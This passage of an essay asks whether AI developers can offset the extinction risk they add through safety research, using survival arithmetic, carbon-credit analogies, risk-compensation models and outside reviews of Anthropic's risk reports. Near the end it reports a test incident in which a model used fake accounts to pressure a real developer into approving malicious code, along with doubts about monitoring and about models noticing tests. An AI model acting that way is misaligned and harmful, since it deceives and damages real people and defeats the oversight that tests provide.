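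Someone who judges actions only by the prospects they create needs no limit on offsetting, but also has to excuse Carolina the mercenary once she has thrown her vest to the crowd.

Defenders' best argument appeals to the total risk. A developer that lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 prevents 80 million expected deaths, and it seems perverse to tell it that no offset could ever be enough. But if the developer did the same safety work without building AI, the risk would fall to 7 percent, preventing another 160 million expected deaths. If it really couldn't do the safety work without building, John and colleagues need not forbid it to build, since they accept that an otherwise wrong act can be permissible when it is necessary to save enough people.

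They disagree with the defenders mainly about a company that could do the safety work without building AI but chooses to do both. The public is safer with such a company than without it, and has good reason to want its safety research to continue. But people can still object to the two points of risk the company did not have to add.

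## Measuring added and removed risk on one scale

Those two points of added risk and the three that the safety work removes are invented. A real developer would have to find out how much risk it adds and how much it removes, and it could fail for three reasons. First, the risks may differ in kind, so that no amount of one equals any amount of the other. Second, they may be comparable in principle, but nobody can measure them on a common scale. Third, people may be able to estimate both, but too roughly to decide whether to build. Better measurement would help with the second and third problems, but not the first.

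### Extinction and dictatorship

Carbon offsets mostly avoid the problem of comparing different kinds of harm. A commenter on *Ethical offsetting is antithetical to EA*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, pointed out that carbon dioxide molecules are "pretty interchangeable", so someone who removes as many as they added has dealt with the harm directly. Other harms can be quite unlike the ones that people prevent to make up for them.

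The developer in an earlier example lowered the risk of catastrophe from misalignment by three percentage points and raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by one. To judge whether the reduction made up for the increase, we have to compare how bad it would be for everyone to die with how bad it would be for everyone to lose their freedom.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for whether two options are equally good when neither seems better than the other. A student may think that a career in law would be neither better nor worse for her than one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for lawyers would make law the better choice. It probably wouldn't change her mind, so they aren't equal. The same test applies to the developer's three-for-one trade, which someone may think leaves the world neither better nor worse. If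 removing 3.1 points instead of three would not make the trade a clear improvement, then its two sides were not equal.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Raz thought the options cannot be compared. Ruth Chang thinks they can, but that they are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. She argues from the example of a very bad sculptor, who can be compared with Mozart because he is clearly less creative. If the sculptor improved by small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, no single step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither seems better and they are not exactly equal. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so that in the middle of the range it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

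An offset has to be at least as large as the harm. If Raz or Chang is right about the trade between extinction and dictatorship, that condition is not met, because the reduction in risk is neither greater than the increase nor equal to it. If Broome is right, the condition is not clearly met. Under all three views, the developer cannot truthfully claim to have offset the risk it added.

This applies only when neither change in risk is much larger than the other. If the developer lowered the risk of extinction by three percentage points and raised the risk of dictatorship by a ten-thousandth of a point, hardly anyone would refuse to compare the two changes. The developer could also avoid the comparison by lowering each risk separately, as Deigan's constraint would require anyway.

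### The chance of surviving ten years

Risks are easier to compare when they are all risks of extinction. Extinction is the same outcome whether a misaligned AI or an engineered epidemic causes it, so both risks can be measured on one scale, the probability that humanity survives a given period. If the risk of extinction is *h* each year, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The yearly survival probabilities multiply because people face next year's risk only if they survive this year's.

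As an illustration, suppose that everyone except one developer poses a risk of 1 percent a year. The chance of surviving ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, which leaves a ten-year risk of 9.6 percent. The developer's capability work raises the yearly risk to 1.5 percent. Its safety work has no effect for three years, then cuts the total by 40 percent, to 0.9 percent a year. The chance of surviving ten years is now

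0.985³ × 0.991⁷ ≈ 0.897,

so the ten-year risk is 10.3 percent. Although the yearly risk has been lower than it would have been without the developer for seven of the ten years, people have still been less likely to survive the decade.

They are worse off because the developer adds half a point a year for three years and then takes off only a tenth of a point a year. It needs about 15 years to make up for the first three, and it breaks even just after year 18. Let *L* be the number of years before the safety work takes effect, *h*₀ the yearly risk without the developer, *h*₁ the risk with it, and *h*₂ the risk once the safety work has begun to help. As long as the yearly risks are small and *h*₂ is below *h*₀, the developer breaks even after about

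*L* × (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*h*₀ − *h*₂) years,

which here is 3 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 18. Anyone who would die of something else before then has a worse chance of living that long because of this developer.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Ten-year risk | Developer breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | just after year 18 |
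| Safety work cuts the total by 30% | 11.2% | never |
| Safety work cuts the total by 50% | 9.3% | just after year 9 |
| Safety work takes effect in year two | 9.2% | just after year 6 |
| Safety work takes effect in year six | 11.4% | just after year 30 |
| Developer raises the yearly risk to 2% | 13.5% | never |

A 30 percent cut is too small because it lowers the total risk only to 1.05 percent a year, still above the 1 percent people would have faced without the developer. The safety work has to remove more than a third of the total. It must also make other people's AI safer, because the cut in the original example is 0.6 percentage points and the developer adds only 0.5.

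A percentage cut also gives more credit to a developer that has made the world more dangerous, because there is more risk to reduce. Capability work alone would bring the ten-year risk to 14.0 percent, and the safety work lowers it to 10.3, a reduction of 3.7 points. If the developer had done the same safety work and built nothing, the risk would have fallen from 9.6 percent to 7.0, a reduction of 2.6 points.

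The 40 percent cut also assumes that the developer does not respond to better safety methods by taking more risk. *notes on risk compensation* models a lab that does. In one version, the extra risk exactly cancels the benefit of more safety work, and in another the chance of survival falls. The developer in the example could cancel its own progress by building models that would have brought the yearly risk to 1.67 percent under the old methods. After the 40 percent cut, the risk would be 1 percent, the same as if the developer had never existed.

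### A scale nobody can read

All of this treats the yearly risks as known, but nobody can measure them directly, and survival so far is very weak evidence about their size. People have a 97.0 percent chance of surviving three years if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and a 95.6 percent chance if it is 1.5 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would put the chance of the lower one at only about 50.4 percent after three safe years, and about 51 percent after ten.

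Insurers can estimate rare risks from records of many drivers and houses, but humanity has only one history, and nobody would be left to revise the estimate after a catastrophe. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how models behave in tests, how often safeguards fail, and how quickly capabilities are growing. This evidence is useful, but turning it into a probability requires a theory of how a catastrophe would happen, and a developer and its critics may well hold different theories.

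### Safety work that arrives late

Carbon offsets also take effect late, and Barry and Cullity calculate how much harm the delay leaves. They start from Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions, without offsets, shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. That estimate assumes that the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If a person emits for 75 years and each offset takes effect on average a year late, the offsets cancel all but about a thousandth of the harm, which leaves about four hours of lost life.

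Barry and Cullity think that convenience or enjoyment can justify a harm this small. For comparison, they calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20, not counting the driver's other victims.

A delay can matter much more for AI risk than for carbon. The fraction of the harm that a late offset fails to prevent is roughly the delay divided by the time over which the harm would have occurred. For carbon, that is one year in 1,000. But if a model is dangerous for three years, until a newer one replaces it, safety work that arrives a year late fails to prevent a third of the harm, and work that arrives three years late prevents none of it.

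Extinction would also prevent any offset that had not yet taken effect. If AI kills everyone in year two, safety work due to take effect in year four protects nobody, whereas trees planted to offset a traveller's emissions keep growing after a typhoon.

In the illustrative case, the chance of a catastrophe in the first three years is 4.4 percent instead of 3.0. Before rounding, the difference is about 117 million expected deaths among eight billion people, before the safety work has had any effect. Even a one-year delay adds half a percentage point of risk, or 40 million expected deaths. If those people had 40 years left on average, the expected loss would be 1.6 billion years of life. The harm from one traveller is not comparable in size to the harm from an AI company, but the four hours were reassuring because nearly all the harm lay far in the future, when the offset would already be working.

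The developer could avoid this problem by holding back its capability work until the safety work was ready in year four. The yearly risk would then be 1 percent for three years and 0.9 percent afterwards. The ten-year risk would be 8.9 percent, lower than if the developer had never existed. This assumes that the safety work does not need the capability work, which developers deny.

A developer has a better reply if its current models are fairly harmless and the danger lies in what it will build later, because safety research that takes three years may still arrive in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives this reply some support. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning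 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If they had, dangerous models may arrive sooner and leave safety researchers less time.

### What a faster developer adds

The best evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

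*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration in progress to help from AI. METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

This is a better measurement than most available for AI risk, but the estimates still vary widely. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), gives METR's rough interval as 1.3 to 3. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that six weeks before METR published, Anthropic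 itself had estimated at least 1.5.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That was a sensible reason, since publishing the evidence might have added risk. But outsiders can't check how METR weighed the redacted evidence, and METR's own researchers did not all agree. The public is therefore less able to judge how much risk Anthropic adds.

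Even a perfect measurement of speed would not measure risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 more steps of progress are coming, each equal to a year's progress at the old pace and each with a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If nobody does any safety work, the total risk is 18.2 percent at any speed. Going faster only means that a catastrophe would likely come sooner if it came at all.

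Faster AI development raises the total risk when safety research takes time. Suppose that after three years of research, people can cut the risk of every remaining step by 40 percent. At the old pace, three steps carry the full risk and 17 carry the reduced risk, for a total of 12.4 percent. If the whole field moves twice as fast, six steps come before the research is ready, and the total is 13.5 percent. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, which gives totals of 12.5 to 14.4 percent. So even if everyone agreed on all the other assumptions, the acceleration could add between about 0.1 and 2 percentage points of risk, a twentyfold difference.

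AI might speed up safety research as well. If that research also went twice as fast, it would be ready in a year and a half, only three steps would carry the full risk, and the total would return to 12.4 percent. The total therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps model developers. METR measured progress on tasks that a computer can grade, and it warned that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Much alignment research is messy in this way, because nobody can easily grade whether a method will keep a much more capable model honest. If AI speeds up gradable work more, capabilities will advance faster than safety research.

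METR also measured how fast Anthropic is moving, but offsetting depends on how much faster the field moves because Anthropic exists. The company may add little to the field's speed if its rivals would have gained as much from their own AI, but it may add more than its own models account for if its progress makes rivals hurry or if they learn from its products.

### What a pledge would have to cost

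Some people have tried to work out the offset in money instead of measuring risk. In August 2026, people worried about AI discussed online a pledge for safety researchers at AI companies. Signers would refuse to work on capabilities, take on only projects they judged to do more good than harm, and keep in touch with well-informed people outside the companies. One participant suggested a different pledge, under which employees would make up for their capability work by donating to safety causes. The participant asked what percentage of salary they would have to donate to cancel out the effect of that work, and listed possibilities from 1 percent to more than 200 percent.

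One guess is that employees would need to spend about 100 percent of their salary on safety, on average, to offset their capabilities work, with a lot of variation between jobs. On the same guess, a unit of safety does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm, so an employee whose work adds one unit of capabilities needs to buy only a twentieth of a unit of safety. If that takes a whole salary, a full unit costs 20 salaries, which makes money a poor way to get more safety.

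The person who proposed the pledge had started from spending instead, guessing that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety and that a 10 percent pledge from all employees might bring the ratio down to ten to one. That works only if nearly all capability spending goes to salaries. If salaries are a fifth of it, with the rest going to computing power and other things, the pledge would bring the ratio to about 50 to one. The ratio also doesn't directly measure risk, since it counts a dollar spent on a useless evaluation the same as a dollar spent on a good one.

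Another estimate is that customers should give 87 cents to AI safety charities for every dollar they spend on a chatbot subscription, assuming that the AI company spends part of that revenue on more powerful models. The person who made the estimate called it an educated guess. It is close to the guess of 100 percent for employees, but the similarity means little because the employee figure is based on the work people do for a company rather than the money they spend on its product.

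Several people raised objections to the employees' pledge that would apply even if someone could find the right percentage. One argued that an employee who works on safety at a company and gives to similar safety projects outside it is supporting the same strategy twice. If that strategy is mistaken, the job and the donation both do harm. A real offset would hedge against this by funding people whose work would still help if the employee were wrong. For example, an employee who thinks it is good for careful companies to lead might give to people who campaign for a halt.

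Another objection was that "safety causes" is too loose a description. A project under that name could make models more capable or harder to align, so a promise to give a certain amount does not guarantee any particular effect on risk. Measuring the gift in dollars obscures the problem of measuring that effect without solving it.

The donations may also affect the donor's judgement. People who give to causes they care about have a reason to keep earning a high salary, and so to do what the company asks. One participant suggested that an employee who wanted to resist this pressure should promise to get rid of everything above about $100,000 a year in a way that does no particular good. This would not offset any risk, but it makes sense as a way to keep one's judgement free. For similar reasons, a person considering a job on a company's safety team promised to donate all the pay above what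 a less lucrative job elsewhere would provide.

Anthropic's leaders have made a much larger commitment. Dario Amodei and his co-founders have promised 80 percent of their wealth to philanthropy, and staff have committed shares too, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). The article treats the promise as an acknowledgement of AI's risks to society, but a gift to philanthropy in general does not offset extinction risk, just as Hiroki's gift to UNICEF does not mend Gemma's foot. The sum also grows with the company's value, so if Anthropic becomes more valuable by moving faster, the founders will have more to give away and more risk to make up for.

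### When estimates differ too much

People could still try to fill in the survival calculation with expert judgement, but the available estimates differ a good deal. Amodei's range is 10 to 25 percent, while most researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent. Nolan's report of Amodei's range gives no period for it. If it covered ten years, it would correspond to a constant risk of between about 1.0 and 2.8 percent a year. The difference between those two annual figures is more than three times the half percentage point that the developer adds in the illustrative case.

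A pessimist and an optimist can disagree about how much danger there is and still agree about whether the developer makes it worse, as long as they agree about the ratios between the risks. Suppose every yearly risk in the example were twice as high, so that people faced 2 percent without the developer, 3 percent with it, and 1.8 percent once its safety work took effect. The developer would still break even just after year 18.

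The calculation depends on how much risk the developer adds compared with everyone else, what share of the total its safety work removes, and when. Hardly any published estimates cover these quantities, because most are for either AI as a whole or one company's own models. The most important numbers in the calculation therefore have the least evidence behind them, and in the table, changing one of them from 40 percent to 30 percent changes the verdict from "after 18 years" to "never".

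One person who is uncertain about the size of the cut can still act on a best estimate. If the cut is equally likely to be 30 or 50 percent, the ten-year risk averages 10.3 percent, the same as with a 40 percent cut, and the developer should not build if it cares only about that decade. But the people who bear the risk have their own estimates, which may reasonably support the opposite decision.

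Leaving the decision to each developer makes a harmful mistake more likely. Suppose building raises the total risk, and each of ten developers has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly concluding that building would lower it. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them builds. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead alone, the one with the most favourable estimate decides for everybody, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too favourable. Commercial incentives would push all ten estimates in the same direction, so each developer's chance of a mistake could be higher than 10 percent.

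The developers could reduce the problem by pooling their estimates and building only if the combined estimate still showed a fall in risk. They could also let outsiders such as METR make the estimate, and publish enough of the evidence for others to check it. A developer unsure whether its safety work would remove 30 percent of the risk or 50 percent could finish that work and test it on existing models before adding any risk. If the reduction then looked closer to 30 percent, the developer would have learned this without first exposing everyone to three years of extra risk.

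## Whether safety research removes as much risk as it is credited with

A developer can test its safety work, but buyers of carbon credits usually can't test what they are buying, because they pay for a reduction that somebody else has estimated. Each credit should represent a reduction of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or of the amount of another gas that would cause the same warming. Researchers have checked the estimates behind a large share of the credits ever issued.

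### Four tests for a carbon credit

A credit makes up for a tonne of emissions only if it passes four tests:

- *Additionality*: the reduction would not have happened without the credit.
- *No leakage*: the project does not push emissions elsewhere, as when loggers barred from one forest cut down another.
- *Permanence*: the carbon stays out of the air, which it does not if a protected forest burns down.
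- *No double counting*: only one buyer or country claims the tonne.

The main assessment, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2024), combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work done without selling credits. The projects accounted for a fifth of all credits issued, and less than 16 percent of their credits represented real reductions. *Cooking the climate books* (Carbon Market Watch, 2024) classes 812 million of 972 million credits as doubtful.

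The share of credited reductions that were real was 68 percent for projects that destroyed the industrial gas HFC-23, 25 percent for those that prevented deforestation, and 11 percent for cooking stoves. Wind farms in China and forest management projects in the United States produced no statistically significant reductions. Craig, who paid for cleaner stoves to offset his flight, would need about nine credits to offset each tonne.

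Independent evaluations of 44 forest projects found that most slowed deforestation, but that together they claimed 10.7 times as much reduction as the evidence justified. To estimate how much forest would have been lost without the projects, their developers compared the project forests with others. If those other forests are losing trees unusually fast, a project appears to prevent more deforestation than it does.

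Nobody has a similar figure for safety research. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast people should develop AI, no one has measured how much protection a month of it provides. In the running example, the developer adds two percentage points of risk and its safety research is credited with removing three, so the research still offsets the added risk if at least two-thirds of that reduction is real. If only 16 percent were real, the research would remove about half a point, and the total risk would rise from 10 percent to about 11.5 percent.

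### The same tests for research

A safety method is additional only if people would otherwise have gone without it or got it later. If a university group would have published the same method eight months after the developer did, the developer can claim credit only for the protection the method gave in those eight months.

The same test applies to individual researchers. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that turning down an alignment job at a frontier company slows nobody down, because an equally good engineer who does not care about existential risk will take it. He offers this as a reason to accept the job, but it also implies that much of a researcher's work there would have been done anyway, so she can mainly take credit for choosing better projects than the other engineer would have.

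Research is a more permanent offset than trees, which can rot or burn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that today's research will keep protecting people from later, stronger models. That assumption fails if a method stops working on those models, which is one of the main worries about "prosaic alignment", the attempt to align AI by extending today's training methods. Halberstadt describes critics who think these methods probably won't work on superintelligence and so only help companies release models sooner. The critics add that the methods reduce the chance of a small disaster that might persuade people to pause.

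Defenders reply that the methods may need to last only another generation or two, until AI can do much of the alignment research. Halberstadt takes this view in *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), although he doubts the methods will carry over to superintelligence. He points out that an AI aligned only in this way has proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. But alignment research is much harder to grade than a proof, which a computer can check.

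Double counting is as easy with research as with laws, since a company, a funder and a university may all list the same paper among their achievements. Leakage, which occurs when a safety method leads somebody to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, is harder to detect. It is most likely with methods that also make AI more useful.

### Research that serves both ends

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop the method because people can often recognise good behaviour they could not define in advance.

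It also turned out to be very good for business. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. That November, the company used the method in ChatGPT, whose success set off the race described earlier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have only half as long to use each generation to make the next one safer.

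Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, defended it in 2023 by arguing that it had brought powerful AI forward only a little, because companies could have made their models useful in other ways, such as training them to imitate good answers. People who defend this kind of work also say that alignment methods have to be useful. A model that does what its users want is worth more to them, and companies are unlikely to adopt a method that makes their products worse.

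Christiano's argument weakens both the case against the method and the case for giving it credit. If companies would soon have found another way to make models follow instructions, much of the safety it produced would have come anyway. If they would not have, the method deserves more credit for safety and more blame for the race. A developer who counts the benefits in *s* also has to count the commercial effects in *a*.

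### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how safe a model is, measure something other than capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the rankings were identical, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

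| Benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups of people equally | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

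For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were therefore at least as good at measuring general capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" to describe presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

Some of these gains may still be real, since a model that knows more medicine will give safer medical advice. But the company would have got them from its capability work anyway, so they may reduce *a* but should not also be counted in *s*. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well.

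Scores on newer safety benchmarks seem to depend less on capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which organisation had made them. Among models from the same organisation, the average correlation between capability and safety was close to zero. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, and scores their answers separately for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

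*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. This suggests that safety depends on what a company does, rather than coming automatically with scale, which supports giving developers credit for safety work. But these tests measure how models behave, and a model's score can stay the same while the harm it could do grows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is more coherent than GPT-2 but might count as less safe because it could help somebody design a weapon.

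### When safer models lead to more capability

Even research that makes AI safer can fail to lower the overall risk if developers respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The AI lab model mentioned earlier, in which safety work can backfire, shows when this would happen.

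Let *S* be the amount of safety work that other people have done and *C* the capability that the lab chooses. More capability makes catastrophe more likely and more safety work makes it less likely, so the model sets the chance of survival at e^(−*C*/*S*), where e is about 2.718. The lab gives catastrophe a value of zero and survival a value of *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it places on life without advanced AI. It then chooses *C* to make its expected value,

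e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*),

as large as possible.

Increasing capability, *C*, raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*, where *S* is the amount of safety work. The lab adds capability until the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, it builds nothing. Otherwise, each extra unit of safety work leads it to add a unit of capability, and the chance of survival is e^(*k*/*S* − 1).

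The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from 2 units to 4.

| The lab's view of life without advanced AI | Survival before | After, if the lab keeps the same capability | After, if the lab responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than catastrophe (*k* = 1) | 61% | 78% | 47% |
| As bad as catastrophe (*k* = 0) | 37% | 61% | 37% |
| Worse than catastrophe (*k* = −1) | 22% | 47% | 29% |

The lab's response cancels the whole benefit of safety work if it thinks life without AI is as bad as catastrophe, and part of the benefit if it thinks life without AI is worse. If it has the more usual view that life without AI is better than catastrophe, safety work makes catastrophe more likely. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

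These results assume that the lab can always gain more by adding capability. Suppose instead that technology, cost or law limits capability. In the first row of the table, the lab starts with one unit. If it can't go above one, people get the full benefit of the extra safety work, and the chance of survival rises to 78 percent. With a limit of 1.5 units, the added capability cancels part of the benefit, and the chance of survival is 69 percent. With a limit of 2, it cancels all of the benefit. Once a lab has reached its limit, any further safety work helps, just as flying became safer once planes were in wide use.

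The lab in the model also knows exactly how much safety it has. If there are 2 units of safety work but safetywashing has convinced the lab that there are 4, it will build as if survival were 47 percent likely, when the real figure is 22 percent. Exaggerating what safety research has achieved can therefore be dangerous as well as unfair to people who rely on the claim. Convincing a lab that its models are more dangerous than it thought has the opposite effect.

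Nobody knows how strong risk compensation is in AI. Many later studies of other technologies have found little or none, though people may take years to change their behaviour. Critics of the model object that AI companies show so little restraint that a new safety method could hardly reduce it. This objection was more convincing before this year, when OpenAI paused its most capable models for safety reasons and Anthropic delayed its Mythos model. A safety method that let either company proceed sooner would have removed some of the protection that waiting provided.

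Halberstadt raises a different objection, that companies without good alignment methods would not slow down, because too much money depends on their releases. He expects they would instead use superficial fixes that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, safety research replaces worse methods rather than caution, and most of its benefit remains.

### Who adopts the research

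A safety method also has to reach the companies that need it most, and according to an argument that circulated this year, it won't without regulation. Careful companies lose time to the extra tests and retraining that new safeguards require, so reckless companies that ignore the safeguards pull ahead. The reckless companies then attract more investment and use their stronger models to speed up their research, which extends their lead. On this view, safety research without regulation makes a reckless company more likely to lead.

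Safety work can cause leakage, in which risk removed in one place reappears in another, as when loggers move to the next forest. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one each build ten models. Each careful model carries one unit of risk and each reckless model carries three, for a total of 40. A new method halves the risk of each careful model, but it slows the careful company to eight models and lets the reckless one build 12. The careful models now carry 4 units and the reckless ones 36, so the total is still 40.

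The premise that safety always slows a company down is the weakest, because customers pay for models that follow instructions and don't leak their data. Even reckless companies want those customers, so they also have a reason to build such models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread across the industry because it improved the product.

A developer has difficulty claiming credit for its safety research whether the method is profitable or costly. Companies may all adopt a profitable method, but they had a reason to develop it anyway and may use it to build AI faster. A costly method is more likely to be one that would not have been developed otherwise, but perhaps only careful companies will use it. A developer can make the best case for research that brings in little money and is cheap to use, such as a free tool for detecting deception that works on any company's models. Much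 of the benefit of costly methods depends on a law that makes everyone use them.

### How well current safety work performs

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophe from misaligned models was unlikely because its models probably did not have strong hidden capabilities, severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm. If the risk was low mainly because of the safeguards and alignment training, that would be good evidence that safety research is effective.

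Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in October, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

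A company can't offset the risk it adds by claiming credit for preventing harm that its models were too weak to do, and the protection their weakness provides disappears as the company builds stronger ones. The review is an outside judgement of one of the most detailed safety arguments any developer has made, and it gives the safety work less credit than the company did. However, it was a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the report, so it doesn't measure what safety work achieves.

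According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Tests of the models themselves are hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

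Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved or the models had become better at noticing tests. The improvement counts towards *s* only to the extent that better training caused it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges more generally that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it.

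Anthropic has also studied which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. A company that reported only those scores would have overstated the improvement, much as a forest project can overstate its benefit by choosing a convenient comparison.

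These experiments show that some alignment training does change how models behave in very different situations, but not that this is typical. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

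In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. On that view, today's methods deserve credit for today's models, but a developer that also uses them to offset the risk from much stronger models is assuming they will keep working, which nobody has shown.

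### Grading one's own offset

People who have done something good may feel entitled to do something bad, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. This would be a serious problem for offsetting, since a company proud of its safety work might become less careful about everything else. In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked people to write stories about themselves using either flattering words, such as "generous", or unflattering ones. Those who used the flattering words then gave a fifth as much to charity as those who used the unflattering ones. In 2010, Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong found that students who had shopped for environmentally friendly products were more likely to cheat and steal afterwards.

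Neither result has held up well. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed three times to repeat the findings of Sachdeva and her co-authors, the last time with 940 people. Jan Urban and colleagues repeated the shopping study three times and found no effect on cheating. In 2015, Blanken and two co-authors combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott later corrected for journals' preference for positive results and got estimates from about zero to 0.18. Moral licensing may exist, but it is too weak and uncertain to count as evidence that safety work makes developers reckless.

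There is better evidence that people judge in their own favour without meaning to. In experiments by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, then read the same case papers. They guessed how much a judge had awarded the injured man and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Students on the injured man's side guessed about $14,500 more on average than those on the defendant's side.

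AI executives, who have far more money at stake, have also taken a side. In October, Amodei replied to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed ways in which Anthropic's conduct fell short of its stated concern about AI. Amodei wrote that the costly things his company did for safety in the past year, including supporting SB 53 and putting strong safeguards against biological weapons in place, "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

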